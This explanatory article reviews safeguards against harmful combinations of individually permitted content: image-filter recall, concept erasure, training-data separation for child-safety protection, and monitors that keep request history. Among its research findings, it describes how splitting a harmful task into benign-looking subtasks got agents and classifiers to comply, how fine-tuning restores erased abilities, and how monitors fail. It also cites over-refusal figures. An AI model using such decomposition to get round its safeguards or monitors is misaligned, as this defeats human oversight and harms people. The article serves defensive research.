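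The picture, the text and their combination each receive one of three ratings, which gives 27 possible patterns, but only 17 occurred. For example, an unsafe text never formed a safe combination. The most relevant pattern is a safe picture and a safe text that are unsafe together. In one case, a photo of a rooftop appears with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like", which suggests the writer is thinking of suicide.

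Palaskar and colleagues compared five models on each pattern. When the picture, the text and the combination were all unsafe, the models gave the right label about 90% of the time. When both parts were safe and the combination was unsafe, they were right only 20% to 55% of the time. A random choice among the three labels would have been right 33% of the time.

In 34% of the wrong verdicts on combinations, the model had labelled both the picture and the text correctly when given each separately. Better detectors for each part would not have prevented those errors. A rule about nudity and real people may be easier to apply than this suggests, because both attributes can be visible in one picture. The rooftop example, by contrast, requires a guess about someone's state of mind.

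The weaker models did better when asked to assess the picture, then the text, and then the combination. GPT-4o's F1 score for the three labels rose from 46 to 54 out of 100. Gemini 2.5's score fell from 65 to 64, so the lack of a step-by-step procedure doesn't explain its errors.

The instructions had a much larger effect on whether a model refused. When instructed to be harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe requests but also 62.4% of borderline ones. When instructed to be helpful, it refused only 10.4% of borderline requests but also only 53.9% of unsafe ones. Rewording the instructions had much the same effect as moving a detector's threshold, and a provider that gives a model a written policy should expect the policy's wording to have some of this effect too.

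Tests without harmless examples can hide this trade-off. All 400 requests in *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) are unsafe in a way that depends on combining a text with a picture. Apple's test, by contrast, has 2,689 unsafe combinations and 5,498 that a model should permit, counting borderline ones as permitted.

Palaskar and colleagues published accuracy and F1 scores for 17 models, from which recall and the false positive rate follow. If $E$ is the number of wrong verdicts and $F_1$ is the score as a fraction, the number of unsafe combinations that the model caught is

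$$\frac{F_1 \, E}{2(1 - F_1)}.$$

GPT-5 had an accuracy of 81.6% and an F1 of 0.746. It therefore caught about 2,212 of the 2,689 unsafe combinations, missed about 477, and raised about 1,029 false alarms.

| Model | Recall on MSTS | Recall on VLSU | False positive rate on VLSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V | 99.5% | about 97% | about 87% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | about 92% | about 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.8% | about 80% | about 22% |
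| GPT-5 | 89.8% | about 82% | about 19% |
| OpenAI o1 | 73.8% | about 62% | about 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.5% | about 82% | about 19% |

GLM-4.1V had the best result of all 17 models on MSTS, apparently because it flagged nearly everything. As a filter, it would block almost nine in ten of the permitted requests in Apple's test. OpenAI's o1 was among the worst on MSTS but had the highest accuracy on Apple's test, so MSTS scores alone are a poor basis for choosing a filter.

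Human annotators caught about 88% of unsafe combinations by the same calculation, with a false positive rate of about 2%. The comparison somewhat favors the annotators, because each one's own vote helped decide the correct label. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.4's results in the test by Lv and colleagues suggest that false alarms have since become less common. Borderline requests also make up 40% of the examples in Apple's test, a larger share than an ordinary service would receive.

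### OpenAI's layered checks

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures for a deployed system, ChatGPT Images 2.0. It tested the system with prompts designed to produce many kinds of forbidden images, including violent and sexual ones. In standard mode, the generator made 3,112 images. An AI grader assessed each image ten times, and by consensus 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then checked which of the 685 its prompt layer and its image layer would have caught.

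It repeated the test in thinking mode, in which the system reasons about a request before it draws. If the image layer has recall $r_I$, the prompt layer has recall $r_P$ and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one catches a violation is

$$1 - (1 - r_I)(1 - r_P).$$

The last two rows of the table follow from OpenAI's counts.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
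| Image layer caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prompt layer caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| At least one layer caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| At least one, if errors were independent | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| Both layers caught | 68.5% | 37.3% |

In standard mode, 27 images got past both layers, compared with about 20 expected if their errors were independent. The prompt layer caught 69% of the images the image layer missed and 78% of the images the image layer caught, so some of the same cases seem to be difficult for both. A gap this large is near the limit of what chance could easily produce. In thinking mode, the difference between 87.5% and 88.0% is about two images, which is no evidence of dependence.

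These layers block a request when either one fires, so together they catch more violations than the better layer does alone. If OpenAI had blocked only when both fired, it would have caught 68.5% of violations in standard mode instead of 96.1%. Letting either layer block a request is reasonable because each is designed to detect violations of the whole policy. A combination rule enforced with a nudity detector and a real-person detector requires both to fire, because each detects something that is permitted on its own.

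The weaker filtering in thinking mode did not lead to more forbidden pictures. OpenAI had trained the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so only 6.7% of images in thinking mode were violations before filtering, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. After filtering, the shares were 0.84% in thinking mode and 0.87% in standard mode. Violations that remain after the model tries to avoid them are probably less obvious, which may be why the layers caught a smaller share of them.

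The recall figures may be somewhat too high, since they count only violations that the AI grader recognised. If the grader and the monitor both miss a certain kind of violating picture, those pictures are not among the 685.

Blocking a request when either layer flags it also combines the layers' false alarms. If two layers each wrongly flag 3% of permitted requests, independently, they would block 5.9% between them. OpenAI (2025) measured this effect for an earlier product, the image generator in GPT-4o, using thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With filters on prompts and outputs, the system avoided a violation in 95.5% of cases and allowed 94.1% of permitted requests. With refusals by the chat model added, it avoided a violation in 97.1% of cases but allowed only 85.6% of permitted requests. Ordinary users would probably have met fewer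 refusals, because the testers' permitted requests were likely to be closer to what the policy forbids.

ChatGPT Images 2.5, whose card OpenAI published on 8 September 2026, analyzes uploaded images and prompts together. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had described input blocking as a check on whether "any input violates policy". That check could miss a harmful pair of individually acceptable inputs unless the monitor also considered them together.

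The new card has separate results for sexual prompts. Among prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images, 0.52% led to a violating picture with Sunburst and 1.04% with Flare, the two new models, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. These percentages would fit one, two and four failures in a test of 193 prompts. With so few failures, the differences are not statistically significant, and the true rate for Sunburst could be nearly 3%. The results also cover the whole system, so they cannot show how much the combined analysis contributed.

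Safeguards mostly blocked sexual prompts. With Sunburst, they blocked 89.1%, and another 10.4% led to a harmless picture. For prompts about hate, they blocked 11.9%, and 87.7% led to a harmless picture. The test of sexual prompts therefore probably measures how well the system recognises sexual content more than whether it can tell a real woman from an invented one.

OpenAI notes that its findings apply to a fixed set of prompts, whereas people who want forbidden images can keep changing their approach. Kern (2026) reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that in October 2026 researchers evaded the nudity filters of both OpenAI and Google.

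Neither card for ChatGPT Images reports recall for sexual images of real people. The card for Images 2.5 counts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards and several other things. Both cards also omit the overblocking rate, so readers can't tell how many harmless requests the two products refuse in exchange for their high recall. OpenAI had published both recall and overblocking rates for Sora 2 in September 2025, with separate results for sexual content that used a real person's likeness.

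## Can a model be built that makes each part but not the combination?

Every filter described so far is applied to a model that can already draw the forbidden picture. If a developer could build a model that can draw real people and nudity, but not a real person nude, a filter's misses would do much less harm. Such a model would be especially useful as an open-weight release, where the developer publishes the trained parameters (weights) and anyone can run the model on their own computer without filters.

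Removing nonconsensual images from the training data would not be enough to stop a generator from making them, because it can still combine what it learned from separate pictures. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation, and users rely on it whenever they ask for something that no one has photographed, such as a chair shaped like an avocado.

### How a model combines things it learned separately

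Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt steering each step. If the model has learned how "blue" and "triangle" each affect a picture, both words can steer the same picture, even if no training picture showed a blue triangle.

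Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested this with pictures simple enough to control completely. Each showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small, so there were eight possible kinds. The researchers trained a diffusion model on only four of them, a starting kind and three others that differed from it only in shape, only in colour and only in size, respectively. The model received a three-digit code instead of a sentence, so it could not fail by misreading words. Three classifiers then judged the shape, colour and size of each generated picture, and the researchers multiplied the three probabilities to get a score.

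The model learned the four training kinds first. Around the 20th pass through the data, it began to draw the unseen kinds that differed from a training kind in one property. Around the 40th, it suddenly learned to draw the small blue triangle, which differed from every training kind in at least two.

Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden jump with a simple model. Suppose a combination needs $n$ separate abilities, and the model has a chance $p$ of acquiring each one at every training step. After $t$ steps, the chance that it has all of them is

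$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

If $p$ is 5% and $n$ is 3, a model has a 64% chance of having a given ability after 20 steps, but only a 26% chance of having all three. After 100 steps, the chances are 99% and 98%. Multiplying probabilities in this way also lowers the joint recall of two detectors, but here it only delays the combination. A developer who trains a model until it draws each part well has usually also trained it to draw the combination.

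The order of learning was partly the same for photographs of celebrities, where the three properties were gender, smiling and hair colour. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models, which sometimes fail to combine things for no obvious reason. For instance, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew lizards in unusual colours but struggled to do the same with pandas, changing the background or lighting instead.

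The small model also failed when its training pictures linked two properties too closely. In one version of the experiment, it drew small triangles instead of small circles. A developer might try to exploit this by training a model on nudes only in paintings and on real people only in photographs. But users expect an image generator to be able to turn a painting into a photograph, and that ability would undo the separation.

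Later research has looked for the mechanism. At each step, a diffusion model calculates a score, the direction in which to change the noisy picture. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) proved that one form of composition is equivalent to having local scores, meaning that the score for each region of the picture depends on only a few pixels and a few of the user's conditions. If one condition governs the left of a scene and another the right, the model can handle a new pairing because neither region's score depends on the whole combination.

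In tests on simple scenes, only the models with local scores could draw more objects than appeared together in their training images. Forcing a failing model to use local scores fixed it. In SDXL, a much larger model, Bradley found little of this separation between conditions in the pixels but found evidence of it in the model's internal features. The mechanism is therefore better established for simple scenes than for realistic pictures of people.

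### Leaving one part out of the training data

If a model will combine whatever it has learned, a developer can withhold one of the parts. Stability AI did this in 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image model, by removing nude images from its training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that they "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model" ("nsfw" means "not safe for work", or explicit material). He was concerned about sexual images of children, but a model trained without nudity should also be unable to make nude images of adults.

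Stability AI left out training images that software had scored high for explicit content, but the removal was incomplete. Other researchers later found that the 2.x models could still produce sexually explicit pictures, according to Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), from the US child-safety organisation Thorn, recommends that developers of open models keep pictures, videos and recordings of children out of any training dataset that contains adult sexual content. The reason is compositional generalisation, which means that a model trained on both may combine them even if it has never been trained on an abusive image. Separating them should make deliberate misuse harder, including by people who train the model further, and make an innocent prompt less likely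 to produce such an image. The paper cites the experiment by Okawa and colleagues as background.

Thorn asks developers to prevent an open model "from having both" kinds of material in its training data. Storing them separately and then training one model on both would not follow this advice. For any one model, separation therefore means giving up one of the parts. For models that make people look younger, Thorn specifically advises keeping adult sexual content out of the training data.

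According to a case study from Partnership on AI (2024), an industry and civil-society group, an earlier model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is uniquely high-risk partly because its developers trained it on explicit images of adults alongside ordinary pictures of children. Its training data also contained some actual abuse material, so its behaviour doesn't show what recombination alone can produce. Stability AI has since committed, in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, to separating depictions of children from adult sexual material for its image, video and audio models.

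A year later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that several leading companies had filtered abuse material from their training data, but that more of them needed a defence against recombination. Thorn relied partly on the companies' own accounts and did not verify them.

Separating the parts in the training data works better for preventing sexual images of children than for preventing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A developer can at least try to remove every child from a dataset of adult material, but a nude photograph of an adult nearly always shows a real person. Removing celebrities from the data would protect only people whom the model could otherwise draw from a name, because a user could still upload a photo of a colleague. To prevent NCII, the developer would therefore have to remove nudity instead.

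### Testing the removal of one part

Creţu and colleagues tested how well this kind of filtering works. They could not legally or ethically try to produce abuse material, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. They removed pictures of children from the training data, kept pictures showing glasses, and checked whether the resulting model could still generate a child wearing glasses.

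The researchers compared more than 20 ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best one combined a long list of words for children with a model that examined both the picture and the caption. It found 93.9% of the pictures with children in one dataset, but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. At that detection rate, a dataset of billions of images would still contain millions of pictures of children after filtering.

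They then trained image models from scratch on two public datasets, with and without the filter.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Estimated pictures of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Their share of the remaining images | about 0.6% | about 2% |
| Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success | 12 | 9 |

The last row comes from the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts, which is $1 - (1-r)^n$ if each attempt succeeds with probability $r$. If it takes 12 attempts to reach 95%, then between 22% and 24% of single attempts succeeded. If it takes 9, then between 28% and 31% did. A picture counted as a success if a human rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child with glasses.

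Filtering made the combination harder to produce, and the children in the pictures looked seven to eight years older on average. But a defence that fails within a dozen attempts gives little protection unless something else limits the number of attempts. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can suspend an account after a few suspicious requests, but nobody can cut off a user who runs the model on their own computer.

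Okawa and colleagues had been more hopeful about imperfect filters. In their experiment, the model learned to change a shape only once the training data held enough examples, so they suggested that a filter might succeed by keeping the number of examples below a threshold. Large models may have such a threshold too, but the filter used by Creţu and colleagues evidently left far too many pictures, even though it was the most sensitive one they tested on CC3M.

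More thorough removal also takes out more permitted content. The filter removed over a quarter of each dataset, and the model trained on LAION-Face became worse at drawing playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues also describe an earlier model whose developers removed all pictures of people from the training data and then could not get it to draw people at all, even in harmless pictures. The removal apparently worked, but few users would want such a model.

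### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Training a large model again is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to remove a concept from one that already exists. Most methods adjust the model's weights until it responds to the concept's name as if the name meant something else, or nothing. A common version compares the model's predictions with and without the concept. Let $v(z, c)$ be the original model's prediction for a noisy picture $z$ when the prompt names the concept $c$, and let $v(z, \varnothing)$ be its prediction with an empty prompt. The developer trains the new model so that

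$$v_{\text{new}}(z, c) \approx v(z, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[v(z, c) - v(z, \varnothing)\big].$$

The difference in brackets is what the concept's name adds to the image. Subtracting it with strength $\eta$ steers the new model away from the concept. A second stage of training keeps the model's predictions for other prompts close to what they were.

This method removes too much when used on a combination. The phrase "child drinking wine" adds a child, a glass and wine to the picture, so steering away from everything it adds also damages ordinary pictures of children and of wine. A method for combinations has to change how the model responds to the whole phrase without changing how it responds to each part.

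### Erasing only the combination

Nie and colleagues designed their method, COGFD, to do this. It first finds other combinations with the same theme, such as other ways to picture underage drinking. One language model proposes related combinations and breaks each into its parts. A second checks the proposals and sends back errors for correction until it finds none. The results form a graph whose links show that two combinations mean the same thing, that one includes the other, or that a combination consists of certain parts. The system then picks a new combination from the graph and repeats the process.

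The second stage retrains the image model. For any phrase $x$, let $D(x)$ measure how far the new model's predictions differ from those of the original. For a combination $m$ with parts $c_1, \ldots, c_k$, training minimises

$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{D(c_1) + \cdots + D(c_k)},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first term shrinks as the new model departs from the original on the combination. The second grows if it departs on the separate parts. Nothing in the formula specifies what the model should draw instead of the combination, only that it should be different.

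$D$ counts only the early steps of drawing, when a diffusion model settles the main shapes and layout. Details such as fine texture come later. When Nie and colleagues used the first quarter of the steps, the score for how well pictures matched the erased combinations fell from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for the separate parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8. When they used the last quarter, the score for the combinations fell only to 31.0.

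Without the graph's links from combinations to their parts, training had no list of things to protect, and the score for the parts fell to 25.0.

Nie and colleagues tested COGFD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against five methods designed for single concepts. In one test, they erased 100 combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch style, until a classifier could no longer recognise either the object or the style in pictures of the erased combination. Then they asked the model for other combinations that shared the object or the style, such as a cat in another style.

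| Method | Object recognised when the new request shares it | Style recognised when the new request shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| COGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| CA | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

COGFD was the only method that kept both parts above 90%. SalUn mostly destroyed the style, and FMN did more damage to the object. These two methods seem to have blocked the combination largely by removing one of its parts, which amounts to banning that part in every request.

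Another test covered ten harmful themes, including underage drinking, with 100 combinations for each. The researchers gave each method one combination to erase and then generated 495 pictures from the other 99. People who checked the pictures found far fewer inappropriate ones from COGFD than from the other methods, presumably because its graph already covered many of the variations.

These results are encouraging, but COGFD left most of the problem unsolved in Zhang and colleagues' independent test. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026) also describes existing methods for erasing several concepts as insufficient at large scale, especially for combinations of an object and a style.

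Sexual images of real people would be harder still to prevent. COGFD works on combinations that someone can describe in words. A developer could use it to separate nudity from one named actress after another, but no phrase identifies a woman the model has never encountered. The concept "real person" doesn't help much, because a photorealistic face looks the same whether or not it belongs to someone. To protect everyone, the developer would have to separate nudity from all lifelike people, which would also remove most of the permitted nudes.

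An editing model offers a better opportunity because it receives the uploaded photo. A developer could in principle train it never to increase nudity when the upload shows a lifelike person, while still allowing nudes generated from text alone. The rule would depend only on what the images show, so the model would not need to know who the person was. It would wrongly block edits of people who had consented, and it would not prevent nudes of celebrities whom the model could draw by name.

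### Removing several things from one scene

Some research on "compositional" erasure aims to enforce several blanket bans at once rather than ban a combination. *Mosaic* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2026) removes several unwanted things from the same picture. If the targets are Mario and a polar bear, neither should appear, even alone. In logical notation, where $\neg$ means "not", the goal is $\neg A \wedge \neg B$. A combination rule requires only $\neg(A \wedge B)$, which still allows either one alone.

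Its method could still be useful. Adapters are small add-on files that people normally use to teach an existing image model a new person, style or subject. Ko and colleagues instead trained a separate adapter to erase each target. They noticed that an adapter changed the model's predictions mainly in the region where its target would have appeared. At each early step of drawing, Mosaic compares the original model's predictions with those of each adapted version and uses the adapted prediction only in the regions where they differ.

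Mosaic was tested on FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, with prompts from a new collection of about 28,000. For scenes with two cartoon characters, its success rate was 55%, compared with 29% for an older method called MACE and 4% for EraseAnything. For scenes with a character and an object, the rates were 34%, 21% and 3%.

Much of the difficulty was in erasing single things. Used alone, the adapter for Luigi succeeded every time, but the one for wolves succeeded only 16% of the time. The method also took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary image generation, and it works better for things that occupy a definite part of the picture than for artistic styles, which cover all of it.

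Locating regions of an image could help a combination rule with the binding problem. A system that could locate both a particular person and nudity might intervene only where the two regions overlapped, and leave alone a senator standing in front of a painted nude. Ko and colleagues did not test such a rule, but they showed a few examples of removing celebrities from scenes.

### What erasure does to permitted pictures

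Erasing a concept from an image model often harms pictures unrelated to that concept. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, measured this with SEE, a set of 5,056 prompts about 79 kinds of everyday object. The prompts vary the object's size, colour and material, as in "a small red wooden car". They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four pictures for each prompt.

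Before erasure, the target appeared in about 93% of the pictures that were meant to show it. Afterwards, it still appeared in 23% to 34%, depending on which of the six methods was used. The success rate for permitted requests fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%.

In one of their examples, the researchers erased the combination "red car", and a request for a red bus then produced a white one. They had aimed to remove only red cars, but the method weakened the link between red and vehicles in general.

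Erasing a broad category also left many of its members intact. After "vehicle" was erased, a request for a car could still produce a car, and such failures occurred in more than 80% of cases across six categories. This is a problem for a rule about real people, a category with billions of members, because erasing "real person" would probably have little effect on requests that used someone's name.

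Erased models also attached properties to the wrong objects. When "couch" was erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant produced no couch but two blue plants. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage and report increases of 17% to 26%, depending on the method. If a rule depends on who is nude, leakage could be worse than a failed request, because the model might move a property from an erased person to someone else. SEE excludes people, so it does not measure how often this would happen.

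In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) studied the removal of nudity itself. They applied 17 methods or variants to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested harmless requests such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The table shows seven of the 17. The second column gives the share of 200 nudity-related prompts for which erasure worked, and the last two give changes relative to the original model.

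| Method | Nudity removed | Average score on harmless combinations | Drawing two requested objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.5% | 0% | −2% |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1% | −24% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −11% | −32% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −17% | −31% |
| SPM | 59.0% | 0% | −8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −37% | −43% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −84% | −99% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong erasure usually damages a model's ability to combine things. EraseDiff, the extreme case, removed all nudity but left the model hardly able to draw anything else. A model that draws badly can therefore look safe, as in the tests of harmful pairs.

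ACE, however, removed nearly all nudity without lowering the average score, so the damage does not seem inevitable. But its score for placing objects correctly, such as one to the left of another, fell by 31%. Its score also fell by 15% on nudity prompts that the researchers had rewritten to be harmless, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man". ACE therefore did more damage to the pictures closest to the erased concept than to the average harmless combination.

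The high removal rates may also be too optimistic, because the same prompt gives a different picture each time the starting noise changes. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested this for nudity with 200 prompts. It set aside the prompts that failed with one fixed starting noise, tried the apparently safe ones with 20 others, and found that nudity could return.

### What survives when others can retrain the model

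A user of a closed service can change the prompt but usually not the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, or train it further. Artists and companies do this to add a style or a product, and the same process can restore something the developer removed.

Creţu and colleagues tested this with their harmless substitute. After modest further training, the model built on filtered LAION-Face needed no more attempts to draw a child wearing glasses than the unfiltered model. The model built on CC3M needed one more. When the researchers taught the models what particular child actors looked like, human raters found no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered versions. The filter had removed many pictures of children, but the person doing the further training supplied the particular child's appearance.

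Better filtering would not have solved this. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a Pokémon character created after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They could not get the original model to draw it, but after fine-tuning, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

That result shows why removing one part gives an open model little protection. The new training supplied the character, and the model could already put glasses on things. Similarly, if a developer removes nudity but leaves the model able to draw people, someone who restores nudity also regains the combination, without any examples of it.

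Fine-tuning does not always work this well. In the experiment by Okawa and colleagues, further training failed to correct the model that had linked size and shape, and sometimes made it forget how to draw things it had previously drawn correctly. But that model was tiny, and its training data had been chosen to make learning difficult. A developer could not count on fine-tuning being as difficult in a large model, which people use because it learns new subjects easily.

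Creţu and colleagues propose a demanding standard for any safety measure built into open weights, whether filtered data, concept erasure or training the model to avoid forbidden requests. Restoring the removed ability should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. Their own filtered models fell far short of this, and they conclude that current methods of filtering children out of training data give closed models limited protection and open models none. Thorn still wants developers of open models to clean their training data and document their tests for misuse, but also asks them to fund research into safeguards that survive later changes to the weights.

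## What if the parts come in separate requests or separate models?

The safeguards discussed so far apply to a single request, picture or model. But a user can get the parts at different times, through different accounts or from different companies, and combine them elsewhere. No safeguard then receives the whole combination, so even a perfect joint classifier could not flag it.

### Facts that become secret together

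Governments faced this problem long before generative AI. Executive Order 13526, the US order on classified information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a sensitive connection that the separate items do not. For example, each supply ship's movements might be public, but a table of all of them would show where a fleet was heading. This rule is easier to apply to a finished table than to someone who looks up one ship at a time.

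In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed the Chinese Wall model, a rule that can handle requests that arrive separately. It came from finance, where a consultant who advises one oil company should not read a competitor's confidential files. The model groups files by company and companies by industry. A consultant may open any company's files unless she has already opened those of a competitor in the same industry. This is a combination rule because each file is permitted on its own, and which files are forbidden depends on what she has already read.

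Brewer and Nash also dealt with leaks through colleagues. Suppose Anna reads the files of a bank and an oil company, and Ben reads the files of the same bank and a rival oil company. If Anna copies her oil company's figures into the bank's files, Ben gets information about both competitors without breaking the reading rule. Their model therefore restricts writing as well as reading. A firm can enforce this because it employs both people and controls the files, but an AI provider can't control what its users do with the answers they get.

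A harmless example shows what a filter needs to remember. The organisers of a village treasure hunt hide a prize in one of 240 houses and let players ask a chatbot for clues. Any single clue is allowed, but no player may learn enough to narrow the search to fewer than five houses. The prize is in a house with a red door (as 48 houses have), on a corner (as 40 are), with a thatched roof (as 30 have). If these features are unrelated, the number of houses with all three is

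$$240 \times \frac{48}{240} \times \frac{40}{240} \times \frac{30}{240} = 1.$$

A filter that receives only the current question has to allow all three clues, because the rules permit each of them. It could protect the prize only by refusing one clue to everybody. A filter that stores each player's questions can allow any two clues and refuse the third, because any two leave between five and eight possible houses.

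This filter fails if two players share their clues. The organisers could keep one history for the whole village, but the filter would then refuse the third clue even if three strangers had each asked for one.

### Splitting a task for a language model

A user can get a language model to help with a task it would refuse by requesting the parts separately, because ordinary users might also want those parts. A weaker model without safeguards can then assemble the answers, even if it could not have completed the task alone.

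In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much splitting a question helps in getting it answered. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite biology questions from an existing test to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates met these conditions, which left 50 multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the researchers got the correct answer by asking each model directly and by using a weak model to split the question and combine the replies.

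| Model | Asked directly | Asked in parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

Splitting questions into parts helped most with the models that refused most often. It lowered accuracy on biology questions that models don't refuse, so the gain came from avoiding refusals. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet somewhat exaggerate the benefit, because refusals count as wrong answers, while random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. Both models answered fewer than half of the parts, so their safety training still had some effect.

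Newer models have the same weakness when they work as agents, using software to carry out tasks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks, including falsifying audit records and stealing data, in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and a messaging system. The researchers started from 101 handwritten templates, each a graph of steps that depend on one another, so that no single step would complete the task. A language model then split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

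The researchers gave each subtask separately to three safety classifiers to check that it looked harmless. The classifiers labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks benign. Such a filter would still catch some attacks. If each subtask had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, an attack with six subtasks would have a $1 - 0.97^6$, or about 17%, chance of being flagged at least once.

Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, they refused any part of only 5.5% to 16.6%. They fully succeeded on at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, but on between 42.7% and 68.3% of the split ones. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 23.8% of the whole tasks, yet its success rate still doubled, from 15.7% to 32.0%. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from giving the agents smaller, easier jobs.

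Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation after every subtask, so the agents had no memory of earlier ones. The parts were combined only in the workplace's files and databases. The researchers did not test a separate monitor, and one with access to the earlier requests might have done much better than the agents.

### Monitors that keep history

Brown and colleagues tested a simple form of memory for their biology questions. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, scored 0.60 on separate parts of questions and 0.76 after training on similar parts. The test was difficult but fair because the harmless examples were also parts of biology questions.

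They then kept a list of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge the list as a whole. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the latest ones, because a user can push harmful requests off a list of recent ones by sending harmless ones. But false alarms still increased considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's history.

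Three studies tested monitors with different kinds of memory. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors that read one message with monitors that read a whole conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that links suspicious requests from different accounts. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one that compares each request with earlier ones from all users, without using account information. The tests differ, so the recall figures are comparable only within a study.

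| Study | What the monitor uses | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | One message | 78.4% | Up to 10% |
| Pramod and colleagues | The conversation so far | 95.6% | Up to 10% |
| Brown and colleagues | The current conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| Brown and colleagues | Related requests across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| Sun and colleagues | All earlier requests, without accounts | Over 76% | Under 0.2% |

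The monitor that read whole conversations had the highest recall, but a false positive rate of 10% would be far too high for most services. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were attacks, the monitor would catch about 96 of them and wrongly flag up to 9,990 others, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The monitor also rereads the conversation at every message. Unless it can reuse earlier work, it has to read 2,485 messages' worth of text for a conversation of 70 equally long messages.

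Pramod and colleagues also checked whether monitors raised their flags between the agent's first harmful action and the completion of the harmful goal. The monitor with 95.6% recall did so in only 16.6% of attacks, and the best monitor on this measure did so in 49.5%, mostly because flags came too early. Many were only slightly early, since also counting flags raised up to four messages before the first harmful action increased the rates by 14 to 27 percentage points. An early flag still prevents the harm, but a combination rule is supposed to permit the separate parts, so a monitor that blocks the early steps may be refusing something the rule allows.

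Monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent had refused to do anything harmful. Monitors designed to judge the agent's actions typically flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations, depending on the model. A provider that automatically suspended flagged accounts would therefore punish some users for requests that its model had declined. All these conversations were synthetic, and one model wrote both the agent's side and the tools' replies, so the rates could differ on a real service.

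The cross-account monitor uses an ordinary monitor to give each request a suspicion score, then groups the request with others of similar meaning. If the request looks suspicious, or its group contains enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse. Most requests never reach this step, so about 99% of traffic had almost no added delay.

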